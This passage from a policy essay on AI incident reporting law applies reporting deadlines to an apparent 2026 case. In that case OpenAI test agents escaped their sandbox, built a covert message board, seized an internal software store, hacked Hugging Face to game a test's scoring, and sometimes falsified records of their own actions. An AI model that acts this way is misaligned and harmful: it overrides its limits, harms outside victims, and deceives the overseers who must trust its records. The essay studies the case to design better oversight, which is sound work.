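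Stolen customer data is usually discovered because the thieves use it or sell it. The optician learned of its breach from a customer who had received a fake email. By contrast, nobody outside OpenAI could have seen its models swapping answers between training runs. Even when an agent attacks another organisation, the victim may notice the damage without knowing whose agent it was. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous agent, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*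 (2025), California's law provides no systematic way to check compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

A controller must also inform the people affected by a high-risk breach. Once thousands of customers know, telling the regulator as well does the company little further harm. Many AI incidents, however, have no identifiable victims, so the report to the authority may be the only way anyone outside the company would learn of them.

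That report can also reveal much more than a breach report does. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and OpenAI had switched off the safety classifiers that normally block risky cyber activity. A full account of such an event shows what the company's next product can do and how badly its test environment contained it. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, expect developers to worry about leaks to competitors, damage to their reputation, legal liability, and rivals that do not report. SB 53 keeps reports out of public records requests and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), tells state agencies to consider the risk of disclosing trade secrets. But the state can still share a report with other public bodies, which increases the risk of a leak.

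For most controllers, the costs of reporting are legal fees, some lost customers and perhaps a fine. A frontier developer may have to delay a release worth far more. In the month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security. It said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI needed those safeguards because of what its models did and could do, so it would have needed them even without disclosing the attack. But a company that has reported an incident cannot easily put off the repairs. A report can also lead to lawsuits or a stricter law. Just before a share offering, delaying a report by two months could be worth a great deal to the company, although investors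 who bought in ignorance might then sue.

Controllers and developers both make the initial decision about whether an event is reportable. A controller must at least record the breaches it does not report, and the law defines a breach fairly clearly. A developer in California may have to decide whether its model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". State officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Arnold and Llerena consider it uncertain whether the incident met the threshold, and object that a developer often cannot tell without the information that a report is supposed to produce.

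Companies in other industries have exploited vague thresholds and loopholes in reporting rules. Wei and Heim report that when the US road safety regulator's rules on defect documents were unclear, carmakers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One carmaker later recalled cars for the same problems the regulator had identified. Wei and Heim also cite a study by Kesari, which found that in US states that exempted encrypted data from breach notification, companies did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key.

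Finally, very few companies train frontier models. In January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers under SB 53's definition were xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI counted as large, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The number is probably higher now, but even with a dozen companies an anonymous report would be easy to trace. The small number also has an advantage, because an authority could assign an official to each developer, which no data protection authority could do for every online shop.

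### When silence pays

Suppose a company considers only its own costs. Let *R* be the cost of reporting an incident promptly, *p* the chance that somebody discovers the incident if the company stays silent, and *D* the added cost of being found out. *D* includes everything the company would lose compared with keeping the secret, such as customers, trust, lawsuits and the fine. The company reports promptly when

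*R* < *p* × *D*.

The table applies this to an online retailer and a frontier developer. The fines are the legal maximums for companies of this size, and one dollar counts as one euro. All the other numbers are invented.

| | Retailer, GDPR | Developer, SB 53 | Developer, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover | €500 million | €20 billion | €20 billion |
| Cost of reporting (*R*) | €0.5 million | €100 million | €100 million |
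| Chance of discovery (*p*) | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Loss if found out, before any fine | €2 million | €200 million | €200 million |
| Maximum fine | €10 million | €1 million | €600 million |
| Expected cost of silence (*p* × *D*) | €6 million | €40.2 million | €160 million |
| Cheaper choice | Report | Stay silent | Report |

The retailer would report even if it expected a fine of only €475,000, the amount Booking.com paid, because not reporting would still cost it about €1.2 million on average. For the developer in California, the penalty hardly matters because it adds only €200,000 to an expected cost of €40 million.

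The AI Act's maximum fine is large enough to change the developer's decision, but only if the developer expects to pay more than half of it, or €300 million. The largest fine for a deficient notification among the GDPR cases described earlier was Meta's €8 million. With a fine of that size, silence would cost the developer €41.6 million on average and would again be cheaper than reporting. A vague reporting threshold also lowers the expected fine. If the developer's lawyers think there is a 50% chance that the incident was not reportable, the expected fine falls to €300 million even if the authority always imposes the maximum, and silence costs the same as reporting.

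The next table starts from the developer's position under SB 53 and changes one or two things at a time:

| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €100 million | €40.2 million | Stay silent |
| Maximum penalty rises tenfold, to €10 million | €100 million | €42 million | Stay silent |
| Maximum penalty rises to €600 million | €100 million | €160 million | Report |
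| Chance of discovery rises to 60% | €100 million | €120.6 million | Report |
| Cost of reporting halves | €50 million | €40.2 million | Stay silent |
| Cost of reporting halves and chance of discovery doubles | €50 million | €80.4 million | Report |

Raising the chance of discovery would probably do more in practice to encourage reporting than raising the penalty, although the €600 million penalty has the largest effect in the calculation. Authorities rarely impose the maximum fine, and discovery also brings losses beyond the fine, such as lost trust. If the chance of discovery were only 5%, the expected cost of silence would be €40 million even if discovery always led to a €600 million fine, and the developer would not report.

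The model treats the company as a single decision-maker, but people within it may disagree about whether to report. An executive whose bonus depends on a release may want to stay silent even when reporting would benefit the company as a whole, and an engineer may insist on reporting regardless of the consequences.

### A thin report, then silence

Staged reporting gives a company a third option, which is to file a vague first report on time and then send nothing more. A less honest Alderfen, for example, could write only that a coding agent acted outside its task and that the cause is under investigation.

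Suppose that under the AI Act a thin report costs the large developer in the table €5 million, and that the authority accepts it as meeting the deadline, so there is no fine if the rest comes out. With a 20% chance that the rest comes out and costs the developer another €200 million, the expected cost is €45 million, compared with €100 million for a candid report and €160 million for silence. A large fine for silence can therefore lead developers to file thin reports rather than candid ones.

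SB 53 makes this easy because it leaves updates to the developer's discretion. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice when a full report would get in the way of containing an incident, followed by a thorough report once the incident is over or when officials ask. That is sensible during an attack, but the second report also needs a fixed date. Otherwise, the developer can delay it by deciding that the incident isn't over.

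A thin report is more useful to the authority than silence, because the authority then knows there is something to ask about. If the authority's questions raise the chance of discovering the rest from 20% to 50%, the thin report costs the company €105 million on average, slightly more than a candid one, even without a fine. The authority could also fine the company for withholding facts it had, as the Irish regulator did with Meta.

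The clearest sign of abuse is a missed update, if the law requires updates. Another is a fix that relies on knowledge the company has not reported. If Alderfen writes that it has no idea of the cause and a week later blocks one kind of hidden instruction, it evidently had a theory. The authority can also compare the report with a victim's account and with the timestamps in the company's internal log. Across many cases, it can look for a developer whose first reports never change while its competitors add to theirs. There may be an innocent explanation, such as simpler incidents, but the pattern would justify a visit from the authority.

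### Why some companies report anyway

OpenAI publicly admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, although no California disclosure rule required it to. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A company that discloses first can give its own account before somebody else does, and the second and third to disclose may attract less attention. But Arnold and Llerena expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Mandatory reporting reduces this disadvantage because competitors have to report too.

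A company can also benefit from warning other developers, since the next warning may come from a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the information its members share has led to concrete safety improvements at their companies. Kolt and colleagues propose strengthening this incentive by sharing safety information only with developers that contribute some of their own.

The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to a reporting duty. That is a good reason to keep sharing voluntary for near misses and early warning signs, but it doesn't justify exempting serious incidents from the duty, because a developer could then tell its competitors about an escape without telling the authority.

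A company can also speak up to influence the law. On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which Engadget called "a surprising 180" (*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had lobbied against the bill in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. In a letter to Governor Newsom that August, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. In 2026, it asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development and for a rule that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information.

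OpenAI's global affairs chief went further in September. Lehane (2026) argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that companies should have to send "prompt written notice" to affected parties when a model in development or evaluation gets around another organisation's security controls and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack but not the visa applications or the false police tip, because the models bypassed no security controls there. It probably would not cover a failed attempt to steal keys either. The notice would go to the victim, not to an authority. Lehane also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents but leaves open which ones.

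Critics suspect that the request also serves OpenAI's commercial interests. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it could protect the company's lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted in the same article, said that large companies may be able to absorb the costs while competitors may not. This objection is fair when applied to compulsory monitoring, which takes engineers and, as OpenAI says of its safeguards, "meaningful compute", but weak when applied to reporting, because a short report takes little work to write. Lehane wants federal safety rules to cover only a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories, which would spare start-ups but not a mid-sized company trying to catch up. OpenAI may well have both motives, and legislators can judge the proposal without knowing which is stronger.

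According to Pho, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have adopted SB 1047, his earlier and broader bill, which Newsom vetoed. The rules should first fix the trigger, which determines what events developers must report. If an event is not reportable, developers face no penalty for hiding it, and the remedies below can do little.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour makes reporting less risky by limiting how an authority or a court can use a candid report against the company that filed it. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has let people in American aviation report safety problems since 1975. The space agency NASA runs the system for the aviation regulator, the FAA. NASA does not regulate airlines, and it removes details that would identify the person reporting. With certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports to punish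 anyone. According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than two million reports, which have revealed hazards that no other source had.

The American railways copied the design, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they considered the system ineffective. Protection from punishment was evidently not enough to make most companies take part. The FAA had involved the aviation industry early in designing its system, and it runs some of its other programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in AI. Wei and Heim also doubt that competing AI developers would volunteer information as airlines do, and warn that a regulator could become too close to the companies.

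Aviation differs too, because a pilot who reports a mistake mainly fears a penalty, which the FAA can waive. A developer also fears that reporting will delay a release and inform competitors, which a regulator cannot prevent by waiving penalties. If a safe harbour removed €30 million of legal risk from the developer's €100 million cost of reporting, the remaining €70 million would still exceed the €40.2 million expected cost of not reporting under SB 53.

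A narrow safe harbour is still worth trying. The authority would not use statements in a timely report as evidence for a fine over the incident itself, but it could use the company's logs, and victims could still sue. A company would lose the protection if it withheld facts it knew or stopped sending updates, so filing a thin report would become riskier. The drawback is that some careless companies would face lighter penalties. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which seems about right because the evidence is mixed and comes from other industries. Kolt and colleagues suggest modelling them on existing ones in environmental and financial regulation.

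The "safe harbor" in SB 53 is something else, the option of complying through a federal standard, and does not protect candid reports.

### Larger penalties

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation. It applies only to large developers, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A maximum based on revenue, like the AI Act's, would make the penalty matter to the largest companies without ruining small ones.

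Companies' willingness to report also depends on what the law punishes. Heavy fines for failing to report encourage them to come forward, but heavy fines for the incident itself discourage it, because a report alerts the regulator. Nearly all of Meta's fine was for the design of its platform, and very little was for its poor notification and records. An AI law could substantially reduce a company's fine for an incident, but only if its first report was prompt and included everything it knew at the time.

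The law should also punish false or careless reports, as Kolt and colleagues propose. For voluntary schemes, they suggest a kind of bond that developers pay in advance and get back gradually for taking part in good faith. A regulator could apply the same idea to staged reporting by returning part of the money after each accepted update and the rest after the final report. The bond would have to grow with revenue, or the largest developers would treat it as a small fee.

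### Raising the chance of discovery

**Whistleblowers** can reveal incidents that leave no trace outside the company. SB 53 protects any employee who tells the authorities that the company failed to report a critical safety incident, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it. Staff responsible for the risk of such incidents can also report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly updates to the board. According to LawAI, these rules also have the benefit of giving a company a reason to tell its staff when it has reported an incident, so that nobody reports it again.

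Suppose 30 employees know of a hidden incident and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 26% (1 − 0.99^30). If better protection raises each person's chance to 3%, the chance of at least one report rises to 60%, enough to make the developer in the SB 53 example report. In practice, employees influence one another, so the true effect could be smaller or larger.

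The protection has gaps. According to LawAI's more detailed analysis, it covers only employees, which leaves out the contractors developers often hire to test their models for dangerous behaviour, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as including contractors. Outside evaluators have no protection either. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, but an employee can also sue for damages. If an incident falls below the reporting threshold, an employee who reveals that the company did not report it may not be reporting a violation. Wei and Heim note that even anonymous channels do not remove the fear of reprisals.

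On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, and Korbak says he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It is not clear from the public facts which account is right. A law could prevent some such disputes by specifying what staff may tell an outside investigator.

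**Third parties** know about a different set of incidents, those that reach other people's systems. Their voluntary reports rarely reach a government. In a European Commission survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a public authority. A duty to report would bring in more reports, but it would burden the victim, who may not know that an AI agent was involved. A volunteer project like RubyGems should not risk a fine for failing to report an attack on itself. The duty would fit best on cloud providers and companies that already have to report cyberattacks. They could also state on the same form whether the attacker appeared to be an AI agent and why they think so. A developer has much less to gain from staying silent about an incident if it knows the victim will report it.

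**Attribution** makes such reports more useful, because victims cannot expose a developer they cannot identify. GovAI recommends making agents easier to trace. Developers could do this by attaching a code to their agents' internet traffic that only the authority could match to a company. The developer's network should add the code, since an agent that has escaped its limits might leave it out. Attackers could still forge codes, and an agent that reaches the internet through somebody else's server would lose its code. The system would also need safeguards for customers, because the codes could make their agents' online activity easy to follow.

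**Audits of internal logs** are the only method here that can reliably detect incidents with no victim and no willing witness. An inspector could draw a random sample of the alerts that a developer had dismissed and check whether any should have led to a report. If the sample covers 10% of the dismissed alerts, a company that hides one incident has a 10% chance of being caught, and a company that hides ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10). Inspectors need technical skill and access to secrets, and a company can still keep an incident out of its log. But there are so few developers that inspecting all of them every year would be affordable.

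SB 53's supporters and critics disagree about how far the law already provides for such checks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe its approach as "trust but verify", under which companies disclose evidence about their safety practices and government bodies check their claims. ARI sees no systematic verification in the law. Regular log audits would provide some verification, but they could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may lead developers to test less rigorously. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by skipping them. Log audits need a similar minimum for monitoring, because otherwise a company could keep its log short by monitoring less.

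## The procedure applied to the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but the company did not connect its models to the break-in until 20 July. The deadline for a first report depends almost entirely on which of these dates counts as the date OpenAI became aware of the incident.

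### What OpenAI knew, and when

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, so they are the company's own reconstruction, made with hindsight. Times are in UTC.

- **Late May:** an internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, which agents have set up in an internal software store, and sees agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents are using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advise that the test does not have to stop.
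- **5 July:** after an outage, responders open a security incident and find that agents have taken administrator control of the store. They take it offline, save its contents and cancel the agents' credentials.
- **7 July:** the tests resume. Just after midnight, agents reach the internet again.
- **11 to 13 July:** agents break into Hugging Face. They run code on 41 of its servers, obtain production credentials and download four private code repositories.
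- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack. It knows that an AI agent was responsible, but the model behind it is "still not known", in the words that Willison quotes.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** a new alert at 12:03 leads OpenAI's responders to another takeover of the store. They begin stopping the tests at 17:37.
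- **20 July:** the responders find Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved on an outside service. Hugging Face confirms that it has already replaced two of them, and the companies conclude that they are probably investigating the same incident.
- **21 July:** OpenAI publicly states that its models were responsible.
- **28 and 29 July:** OpenAI adds two updates to the statement.
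- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside reviewers publish theirs.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the people who led the response on 5 July did not know of the message board or understand why it mattered. Yet the late-May team had seen activity on it, and the responders of 27 June had described it. OpenAI says it is still reviewing why this information did not reach the people who led the July response.

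### Running the clocks

The table counts from each date when someone at OpenAI learned something important. OpenAI gives no exact day for the late-May observation, so the first row uses 31 May, the latest possible date.

| Clock starts | What somebody at OpenAI knew | 72 hours end | 5 days end | 15 days end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May | Agents were using a message board and reaching the internet | 3 June | 5 June | 15 June |
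| 27 June | Agents in a test were using the store as a message board | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the store | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 19 July | Agents had taken control of it again | 22 July | 24 July | 3 August |
| 20 July | OpenAI's models had probably broken into Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

Responders opened the July incident at 19:50 on the 5th, so a 72-hour report would have been due at 19:50 on 8 July, about 57 hours before the agents first obtained data from inside Hugging Face's systems. A five-day limit would also have ended before the break-in, by about nine hours, but a 15-day limit would have ended a week after it was over. If the clock had started in late May, all three deadlines would have passed well before the break-in.

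Existing rules mostly support starting the reporting period on the latest date, 20 July. The EU's Code of Practice counts from when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious incident. The break-in at Hugging Face did not begin before 11 July, and OpenAI found the connection on 20 July. If the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applies, the report was due on 25 July. Article 55 of the AI Act names no starting point. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident, so if this was one, OpenAI had until 4 August.

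The European Data Protection Board's test of "a reasonable degree of certainty" could support several start dates for the clock, depending on what a developer has to be certain about. The clock starts on 20 July if the reportable event is a break-in at another company, and on 5 July at the latest if it is an agent crossing a boundary. By 5 July, responders had confirmed that agents controlled a system from which they were only supposed to download software. There is also a good case for 27 June, when responders already knew what the agents were using the store for.

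OpenAI counts as aware from late May only under the strictest reading, in which any team's knowledge is the company's knowledge. The Irish regulator's decision against Twitter does not go that far, because Twitter's staff had identified a possible breach. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that the late-May team thought it was looking at an incident.

The case also exposes a weakness in the tiered deadlines proposed earlier, which give a developer 15 days to report an event that stayed inside the company. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders could in good faith have put the takeover of the store in that tier, which would have made the report due on 20 July. A better rule would make the report due within 15 days or before the developer restarts the activity, whichever comes first. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report before it restarted its tests on 7 July.

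### Two possible first reports

The next table shows what OpenAI could have written on 8 July, under a law with a boundary trigger, and on 22 July, 72 hours after the second takeover became known. Both columns are reconstructed from what OpenAI later published, and each entry is labelled known, estimated or unknown.

| Field | 8 July | 22 July |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Agents in a cybersecurity test took control of an internal software store and caused an outage. **Known** | Agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. **Known** |
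| How OpenAI found out | Outage on 4 July, alert on 5 July. **Known** | Alert on 19 July, then a comparison with Hugging Face's findings. **Known** |
| Earlier signs | Alert on 27 June. **Known.** Observations by other teams: **unknown** | Alert on 27 June and incident of 5 July. **Known.** Observations by other teams: **unknown** |
| Models | Those in the test, including an unreleased one. **Estimated** from the test schedule | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. **Known** |
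| Safeguards | Filters against risky cyber activity switched off for the test. **Known** | The same. **Known** |
| Outsiders affected | **Unknown:** the search is not complete | Hugging Face and an account on one other service. **Known.** Others: **unknown** |
| Number of agents | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |
| Still running? | Yes. Tests resumed on 7 July after repairs. **Known** | The test is blocked. Other work with the unreleased model is still being shut down. **Estimated** |
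| Likely consequences | Agents may find another way out. **Estimated** | Agents may have used other people's accounts elsewhere. **Estimated** |
| Suspected causes | Weak controls in the test environment; the models' training. **Unknown** | The same, and a search for the test's answers. **Unknown** |
| Measures taken | Store rebuilt, credentials cancelled, the software's maker informed. **Known** | Tests stopped, outside connections cut, Hugging Face informed. **Known** |
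| Next report | 22 July, or at once if an agent reached an outside system | 19 August, or at once if another affected service comes to light |

The most important part of the 8 July report would have been the gap under "Outsiders affected". To fill it, the people leading the response would have had to ask other teams whether agents had reached the internet, and the late-May team knew they had. The entry about resumed tests could have misled the authority, because agents were already online again when the report was due. Even a check of the repairs might have looked reassuring, because on 6 July the rebuilt store had rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses.

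The 22 July report would have included the agents' account on another service, which responders had identified by 20 July. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July mentioned only Hugging Face. A company can have good reasons not to publish such a detail while it is still investigating, but leaving it out of a confidential report to an authority would be harder to defend, as Meta's fine suggests.

### What later changed

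OpenAI (2026) described its first statement as preliminary, and the company's account of the incident changed considerably over the following five weeks.

| | 21 July | 28 and 29 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" | The second model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release | The prototype did most of the work. Agents running on Sol copied some private data into a public dataset |
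| **Other services** | None named | Four accounts on four services, and a few more in other tests | Agents also took control of a customer's application hosted by the cloud company Modal |
| **Scale** | No figures | No other activity of similar severity found so far | 41 servers at Hugging Face; about 700 agents in the attack |
| **Purpose** | To get the answers to the test | No change | Mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to the outside reviewers |
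| **Earlier signs** | None mentioned | None mentioned | Late May, 27 June and 5 July |

The figure of 700 agents surprised people most. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts it with an earlier impression of one or two. OpenAI had not given any number in July. If it had filed a form listing the number of agents as "unknown", readers would have had reason not to assume the number was small.

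The models' purpose is one entry that needed a label. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models were focused on finding a solution to the test. In August it reported that most agents already had the answer they were supposed to find, but wrongly believed that the scoring would also check how they had obtained it. Both accounts involve cheating on a test, so the first was incomplete rather than false. But an authority that relied on the first account might have told other developers to hide their answer files better, which would not have removed the motive.

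A duty to report important changes immediately would have required a follow-up report within 24 or 72 hours of the discovery of each new account. OpenAI published all four accounts together on 28 July and has not said when it found each one, so outsiders cannot tell how promptly it reported them. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the prototype's model family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and stopped another version still in light use. That discovery would also have required a notice within a day. The public update of the same date did not mention it.

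A scheduled report four weeks after 22 July would have been due on 19 August. OpenAI's technical report came a week later and contained far more than most regulators would expect. Hugging Face published sooner, releasing a 23-page account, with contributions from OpenAI, at the same time as OpenAI's seven-point update in late July (Fortune, 2026). That was less than two weeks after Hugging Face's first notice.

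The August report would qualify as a final report on most of the technical questions. OpenAI names four patterns that contributed to the incident: cheating to gain rewards, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. As evidence of the persistence, it reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and that those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board in July. But OpenAI is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs, so an authority should treat the August report as an intermediate one and keep the case open.

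### The outside review

OpenAI let three researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

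The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. The researchers state that, apart from redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclose that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions during drafting.

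The figure of 700 is an estimate. The researchers' data was missing a small part of the agents' activity. There were also so many long transcripts that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they describe these AI readers as often unreliable.

The review's scope is a bigger limitation for questions about reporting. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers looked almost entirely at transcripts from 7 July onwards. The earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. The researchers could therefore describe much of what the agents did, but they could not establish who at OpenAI knew what in late May, or why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. An authority would need to investigate those questions to decide when a reporting clock started, and so far the only answers come from OpenAI.

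### How California and the EU treated the incident

Pho reported in September that California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody was killed or injured, so the only category that could apply was a model's deception of its developer. Arnold and Llerena analyzed the elements of that category in July and thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques, but nothing public at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception arguably did not apply, because this test was meant to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest element to prove was a materially increased catastrophic risk, since the financial harm was limited and any link to a future catastrophe was remote.

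The August findings strengthen the first element. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts examined. A developer could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and that a scorer is not a form of control or monitoring. The third element remains doubtful, although OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world. It was at least less clear in August than in July whether the incident was reportable, but California's law does not require a developer to reconsider that question.

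OpenAI did notify the EU. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that it informed EU officials, and Herbosch and Hannes Bastians specify that it informed the AI Office. The exact date does not appear to be public. The best clue comes from a weak source, an anonymous repost of a news article titled *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. It quotes a Commission official on 31 July as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission bilaterally before their incidents became public. If that is right, OpenAI gave notice on 20 or 21 July, within even the shortest of the periods counted from the alert of 19 July.

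The form of the notice is just as unclear. "Bilaterally" could describe a phone call, an email or a completed template. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission confirmed a formal report, but that report was about the takeover of the wiki. The form matters for a staged duty because an informal notice sets no date for an update. The AI Office also had no enforcement powers until 2 August (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), so it could not yet have fined OpenAI for an incomplete notice.

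Whether OpenAI owed the notice is disputed. Herbosch and Bastians conclude that the incident was reportable under the AI Act. There are three main arguments against this:

- **The harm may not qualify.** Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure. The incident would have to count as serious harm to property or as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.
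- **The main model was never on the market.** The Next Web points out that Article 55 applies once a provider has placed a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the prototype.
- **It happened during research.** Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing.

The second argument is strong for the prototype but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said in July that no model planned for upcoming release was involved, which implies that Sol was already on the market. Sol's agents played a smaller part but took private data from Hugging Face. The reporting duty is therefore, oddly, clearest for the model that did less. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also warns that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach.

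Under the current text, OpenAI was sensible to notify, though a court might well find that it did not have to. A law meant to cover such incidents should apply to any model a developer runs, released or not, as soon as the model affects anyone outside the company.

### Did Hugging Face have to report under the GDPR?

The GDPR puts the duty to notify on the organisation responsible for the data, which in this case was the victim, Hugging Face. The regulation also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there, as Hugging Face does. Hugging Face therefore had to notify a data protection authority if the attack compromised personal data, unless the breach was unlikely to put people at risk.

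OpenAI's description of what the agents obtained suggests that the incident quite possibly involved personal data. The agents used 14 users' login keys, which the users had accidentally exposed. They also took credentials for production databases and for Hugging Face's internal messaging system, and read some rows of private datasets. A login key gives access to an identifiable person's account, and staff messages nearly always contain personal data. However, the agents may not have read the databases they had credentials for, and OpenAI does not say that they copied Hugging Face's user records. The private datasets may have contained only test questions.

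Hugging Face would usually be only a processor for its customers' datasets, but it would be the controller for its own accounts and staff data. Because agents had administrator-level access to part of its systems, Hugging Face would have had difficulty concluding in the first three days that a risk was unlikely. The safe course was to notify, but OpenAI's reports do not show whether Hugging Face did.

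If Hugging Face became aware of a personal data breach by 16 July, its 72 hours ended by 19 July, at least a day before anyone knew the agents were OpenAI's. Article 33 allows reporting in stages, so Hugging Face could have reported an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin, listed the data at risk, and named OpenAI in a follow-up report after 20 July.

OpenAI probably had no such duty. It was not the controller of Hugging Face's data, and it says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. Under the GDPR, the report would therefore have come from Hugging Face, which knew what was missing but not why. OpenAI, which could find out why, owed a report only under AI laws, if at all.

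### What a staged duty would have changed

A staged duty would have made little difference to the speed of disclosure from 19 July onwards, because OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of the alert and the public within about two days. It would have improved the content of the disclosures. The first report would have included the account on the other service, the authority could have asked in July about earlier signs instead of reading about them in late August, and OpenAI would have had to correct its statements about which models were still running.

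A report on 8 July could have done more, but it probably would not have prevented the attack by itself. An official would have had 57 hours to read about an outage in an internal software store, notice the danger and persuade OpenAI to stop its tests again. The report would not have mentioned Hugging Face. A rule requiring OpenAI to report before restarting the tests would have had a better chance, particularly if OpenAI had to state whether the agents had reached the internet and give the basis for its answer, because someone would have had to investigate while the tests were still off.

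The most realistic benefit of early reporting would have come on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it. An authority that had received OpenAI's report on 8 July would have known that OpenAI's agents had recently taken over a system during a hacking test, and could have called the company that afternoon. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's software store, though it is unclear when anyone recognised it. A quick comparison of the two companies' information might have identified the source three or four days earlier. That would have been too late to stop the theft, but it could have prevented the second takeover on 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters and to the passwords stored there.

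This assumes that the AI authority follows the news, has someone available to call, and receives few enough reports to remember the relevant one. It also assumes a boundary trigger. Under the laws in force in July, OpenAI had no evident duty to report the 5 July incident to anyone by any deadline.

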